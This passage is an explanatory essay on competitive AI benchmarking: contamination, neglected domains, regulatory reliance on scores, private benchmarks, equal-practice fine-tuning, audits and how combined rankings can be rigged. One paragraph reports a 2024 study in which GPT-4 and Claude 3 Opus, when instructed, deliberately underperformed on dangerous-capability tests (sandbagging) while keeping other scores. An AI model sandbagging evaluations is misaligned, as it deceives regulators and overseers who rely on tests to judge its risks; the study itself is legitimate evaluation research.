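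This history also fits Hardt's view, since a good test should lead researchers to abandon weaker methods. To tell the two explanations apart, we would have to know how the older approaches would have done with the same investment. Either way, concentration also puts universities at a disadvantage, because they can rarely compete on tests that reward scale. Industry's share of the largest AI models grew from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

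Medicine is the clearest example of a neglected field. Researchers asked doctors what they wanted from AI and compared the answers with existing clinical benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks did not meet the doctors' needs, and none covered the tasks they wanted most urgently.

It is less clear whether the race helps or harms safety research. None of the five benchmarks that all four companies reported in September 2026 measures safety, though companies publish safety results in longer documents such as system cards. Eriksson and colleagues report that benchmarks for privacy, copyright and interpretability were incomplete, and that benchmarks for corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it) hardly existed. But researchers had begun to write many more safety tests. In one survey, about 46% of the relevant safety benchmarks dated from 2023.

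A safety test can also measure general ability rather than safety. Scores on several widely used tests, including TruthfulQA, rise as models become more capable. A company that trains a more capable model can therefore announce a better safety score even if serious safety problems remain.

### What would settle the dispute

Both sides may be right, because competition could speed up work on the abilities that prominent tests cover and slow down work on others. The net effect depends on what researchers would have done without the race.

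An equivalent of ImageNot for language models would test Hardt's view. Researchers would train competing methods from scratch on the same new data and check whether their ranking matches the one on prominent benchmarks. This is affordable only for small models, and it requires companies to reveal their methods.

Researchers could check the critics' argument by writing private tests for abilities that have no well-known benchmark and running several generations of models on them. If those abilities improved almost as fast as those with prominent benchmarks, the neglect would matter little. Slow improvement would be harder to interpret, because the neglected abilities might be more difficult.

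An experiment could separate the effect of publicity from that of a test's importance or difficulty. A funder could commission ten new tests of similar quality, pick five at random, and publicise only those. If models then improved more on the publicised tests, the cause would have to be publicity or chance, because the tests were picked at random. The funder would need new questions for the final comparison, to exclude gains from memorised answers.

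### Why the scores matter outside the industry

In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo argues that defenders and critics of benchmarks often have different uses in mind. Researchers use a score as a compass, to find which direction leads to better models. A regulator or hospital may need a certificate, meaning evidence that a system is good enough to use. A ranking that holds up on new data can serve as a compass even when the scores are too high, but a certificate requires the score itself to be accurate.

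Mistakes in the two uses can also harm different people. A research team that misreads a score may waste a training run, but if an official approves a system that isn't ready, the people who suffer may have had no say in the test. Koyejo cites interviews in which academics considered public benchmarks suitable for tracking research, while people in business and policy often found them inadequate for decisions.

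Buyers use the scores anyway. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers that found external benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. He imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model, without knowing that the test's creators have disowned it. A company can avoid this by trying the model on its own work first.

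Regulators have less room to experiment, since they often need evidence before a system reaches the public. Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre but do not speak for the Commission, list several places where European law relies on benchmarks. Under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks are to inform the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems and the classification of general-purpose models. Early drafts of the Act's code of practice also named benchmarks as a way for developers to assess systemic risks.

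Developers usually benefit from high scores, but if a high score on a test of dangerous abilities brings stricter legal rules, a developer can benefit from scoring low. In 2024, researchers instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on such tests, and the models did so while keeping their scores on harmless ones. The experiment shows that this kind of underperformance, known as sandbagging, is possible, but not that any company has used it to avoid regulation.

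Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks alone can't currently give policymakers the assurance they want. They also warn against trusting a benchmark just because many papers cite it, since a benchmark can become standard merely because it came out alongside a popular model.

### Private and renewed questions

A developer can't train on test questions it can't see. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's questions, answers and other content private. They would make its design public, which covers what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

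Their model is the SAT, the American college entrance test. Its owner keeps the current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Similarly, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests companies' face recognition software on images the companies have never seen. It then publishes detailed reports, which also cover errors that affect some demographic groups more than others.

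These examples show that people can trust a test without seeing its questions. They are weaker evidence that secrecy would keep language models' scores from overstating their ability, because Truong and colleagues compare how five tests work and don't measure how much secrecy reduces inflated scores. Akhtar and colleagues found no clear effect of privacy on saturation, but they studied only four private benchmarks.

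AI tests are also harder to keep secret than school exams. Students forget most questions, whereas a company that serves a model over the internet receives the full text of every question and could store it. The data company Scale AI tries to limit this on its private leaderboards by excluding models that may already have been exposed to the questions. But owners of private tests have to keep replacing questions, which costs money and makes scores from different dates harder to compare.

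Outsiders also have to trust the owner, because they can't check the questions for faults or repeat the analysis. The owner may have a conflict of interest. Scale AI, for example, both ranks models and sells training data to developers, so its customers might get practice material that resembles its tests.

Truong and colleagues don't settle whether evaluators should publish the formula that combines the scores. They count the formula as content, which they want to keep private, but they also say that evaluators should disclose their scoring methods. An economic model they cite offers some support for secrecy. In it, an evaluator announces that it will choose at random between two ways of weighting the tasks, and a worker who dislikes risk then spreads effort across the tasks. But buyers need to know the weights to tell whether a ranking fits their needs.

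Another proposal is to make a test harder as models improve. In a dynamic benchmark, researchers train a model, collect questions that it gets wrong, add them to the data, and repeat. Hardt's group proved that progress on such a benchmark can stall after a few rounds, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. This result concerns questions chosen because models fail them, so it doesn't apply to a mathematics competition that publishes new problems every year.

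### Independent runs with a common harness

An independent evaluator that runs every model itself prevents developers from raising their scores by choosing a favourable harness or publishing only their best run. Stanford University's HELM project, for example, has tested models with standard instructions on 42 kinds of task. It publishes the questions, the models' answers and the scoring programs so that anyone can check its work, although developers can also train on the published questions.

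Epoch AI found that changing part of the harness moved one model's coding score by up to 15 points. Outsiders often can't repeat a developer's test. In a 2024 study that Eriksson and colleagues cite, only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks came with scripts for replicating the published results.

Testing many models is expensive. According to a talk in the Friday Talks (2025) series, running the 176-billion-parameter model Bloom on HELM took 4,200 GPU hours, which would cost $8,400 at an assumed price of $2 per hour. Researchers have tried to save money by running only some of the questions and predicting the results on the rest. But the models people most want to compare are better than the ones used to develop these methods, and the speaker reported that the methods fail for such models.

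A common harness can also be unfair to a model that depends on features the harness lacks. ARC Prize found this with GPT-6 Astra and published two scores. Rerunning the old questions also can't show whether a developer trained on them.

### Equal practice before the test

The evaluator can fine-tune every model on the same data before testing it, as in Chen and colleagues' tune-before-test. Hardt compares models to students, saying that most people would prefer a better student who had prepared less to a worse one who had prepared more.

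This reform has the best experimental support. Equal practice removed most of the lead that newer open-weight models had with the same amount of computing, and it made different benchmarks agree more often about which model was better. Hardt co-wrote the studies behind both findings. Wang and Heckel independently found that their method also brought the rankings on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, closer together. Evaluators can use this method where no training questions exist, and in Wang and Heckel's experiments it preserved rankings that already agreed.

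The evaluator has to pay for the training, and the developer has to allow it. A company with a closed model could let evaluators train a copy on its own servers, but it would have to trust them not to extract its methods. The evidence also comes from small open-weight models, and nobody knows how much training it would take to make the largest ones equally prepared.

Scores taken after equal practice also don't show how well a model works without more training, which many customers need to know because they plan to use the model as it is. An evaluator could publish scores from before and after practice, which would also show how much each model gained. A small gain might mean that the developer had already prepared the model for the test, or that the model learns slowly.

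### Audits and retirement rules

Ganhotra proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail", meaning that every published score should come with the results of a manual review, the unstated requirements in the tests, the checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark.

A made-up benchmark shows why the second score is useful. Suppose it has 70 sound tasks and 30 broken ones.

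| | Sound tasks solved | Broken tasks passed | Full score (%) | Score on sound tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 65 | 15 | 80 | 93 |
| Model B | 68 | 10 | 78 | 97 |

A leads on the full benchmark only because it passes more of the broken tasks.

OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro show that reviews can find serious faults and change a developer's advice. But Ganhotra points out that OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task, so others can't recalculate their scores. He wants the same standard for companies' internal tests. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no scores for rivals' models and didn't describe how it made or checked the tasks.

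Reviewing tasks takes a lot of skilled work. Five engineers examined each of the 286 suspicious tasks in SWE-bench Pro, for a total of 1,430 reviews. Evaluators may be able to concentrate on the worst tests. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) examined thousands of benchmarks and estimated that 5% could have serious flaws.

An audit could also trigger a benchmark's retirement. Developers now decide for themselves when to drop a test, so a company could abandon one as soon as a rival takes the lead. A rule set in advance would prevent this. For example, developers might agree to stop advertising scores on a benchmark once reviewers find that more than 10% of its tasks are broken, or once the top five models' scores are too close to tell apart.

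The evidence for such rules is only indirect. Reviewers judged at least 16.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified to have been seriously flawed from the start. With a 10% limit and a thorough audit at launch, the benchmark would never have become prominent in that form. But the same limit would have ruled out SWE-bench Pro, which measured real progress while scores were still low. Under a rule based on close scores, the verdict depends heavily on how the evaluator estimates chance error.

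### Combined rankings

Many leaderboards combine dozens of tests into one ranking, and the formula they use affects how easily a developer can reach first place. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats each test as a voter and each model as a candidate. Training a model on one test is then like bribing a voter. The researchers calculated how many tests a developer would have to train on to put its model in first place.

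They compared several formulas, including the plain average of all scores and the mean win rate. A model's win rate on one test is the share of rival models it beats, and its mean win rate is the average of these shares over all tests. In this made-up example, every model scores low on the third test.

| Model | Test 1 (%) | Test 2 (%) | Test 3 (%) | Plain average (%) | Mean win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
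| A | 80 | 80 | 30 | 63 | 100 |
| B | 75 | 75 | 28 | 59 | 75 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 26 | 55 | 50 |
| D | 65 | 65 | 24 | 51 | 25 |
| E | 60 | 60 | 20 | 47 | 0 |

Suppose E's developer trains on test 3 and raises E's score on it to 100%. E's plain average rises to 73%, which puts it first. But its mean win rate is only 33%, compared with A's 92%, because E still scores below every other model on the other two tests. If the developer also trains on a second test, E's mean win rate rises to 67%, still below A's 83%, so the developer would have to train on all three tests for E to rank first by this measure.

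The plain average counts all 80 points E gained on test 3. The mean win rate counts only the four rivals E overtook there, and A loses just one comparison. A huge gain on one test therefore can't make up for losses on the others.

Gordienko and colleagues found a similar difference on two real sets of tests. The table shows how many tests the median model's developer would have to train on. Under pairwise majority, the winner must do at least as well as each rival on at least half of the tests.

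| Formula | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tests, 4,507 models) | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |
| Pairwise majority | 12 | 29 |
| Median score | 12 | 23 |
| Plain average | 13 | 16 |

These numbers come from calculations in which the model gets a perfect score, and so first place, on each test its developer trains on, while its other scores stay the same and rivals do nothing. In reality, a leak may add only a few points, and practice on one test may raise or lower the scores on others. The results are useful for comparing formulas but don't predict how many tests a real developer would need.

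The median model is also far from the top, whereas developers in a benchmark race have models close to it. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 1% of models (roughly 44) could reach first place with five tests or fewer under the plain average, compared with about 0.5% (roughly 22) under the mean win rate. The mean win rate halves the number, but a strong contender may still need only a few tests.

Gordienko and colleagues also proved that finding the set of tests that takes the fewest resources to train on is NP-hard under the mean win rate, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This offers little practical protection, because they solved the real cases exactly with existing software.

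A serious disadvantage of the mean win rate is that it depends on which models are in the ranking. Suppose models A and B are compared on three tests, and B wins two of them, so it leads by 67% to 33%. A's developer then enters two more models. They rank between A and B on the test A won, and below both on the other two. A's mean win rate rises to 78% while B's stays at 67%, so A takes the lead although neither model has changed. A leaderboard that uses this formula therefore needs to limit how many models a developer can enter. HELM switched from mean win rates to average scores in 2025, partly because of this dependence.

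### Who would have to pay or agree

Some of these reforms reduce what a developer gains by preparing for a test. Others don't, so developers will prepare for the new questions or the next benchmark instead.

| Reform | Effect on the incentive | Who pays | Who has to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private or renewed questions | ends the reward for memorising old questions, but not for practising similar ones | the benchmark's owner, repeatedly | outsiders, who can't check the questions |
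| Independent runs | end the reward for favourable settings and selective reporting | the evaluator or its funder | developers, who give up control of the test |
| Equal practice | reduces the reward for private practice | the evaluator | developers, who must allow the training |
| Published audits | reduce the reward only if readers ignore unaudited scores | the benchmark's owner or a sponsor | owners, including companies with internal tests |
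| Retirement rules | move the race to another test | users who lose a long series of scores | developers that lead on the old test |
| Mean win rate | makes narrow preparation less rewarding | the leaderboard's operator, at little cost | readers, who get a less intuitive number |

Replacing old questions with new ones only delays the problem if developers can practise on similar material. Retiring benchmarks also only delays it, and retiring them often may make progress look faster than it is. Giving every model the same practice before testing changes the incentive most directly, but it also requires the most from companies with closed models.

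A company has little reason to accept such a reform alone. If it publishes only its score after equal practice while its rivals publish their usual scores, buyers may think its model is weaker. Eriksson and colleagues describe a similar mismatch between companies, which use benchmarks for commercial reasons, and regulators, who must consider the effects on the public. They call for standard ways to judge whether a benchmark is trustworthy, but don't think regulators need to prescribe one set of tests. Regulators and large buyers could apply these standards before relying on a score.

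NIST's face recognition tests suggest how this might work. Any company can submit its software, none sees the test images, and government agencies use the results. Companies that want government customers therefore have a reason to accept tests they don't control.

Institutions that already judge human work could also judge AI work. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* points to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' work. It suggests that scientific conferences, law reviews and writing contests could do the same. Developers would then have to prepare their models for something close to the actual work. However, the judges would spend many more hours grading, and their verdicts would be harder to compare than test scores.
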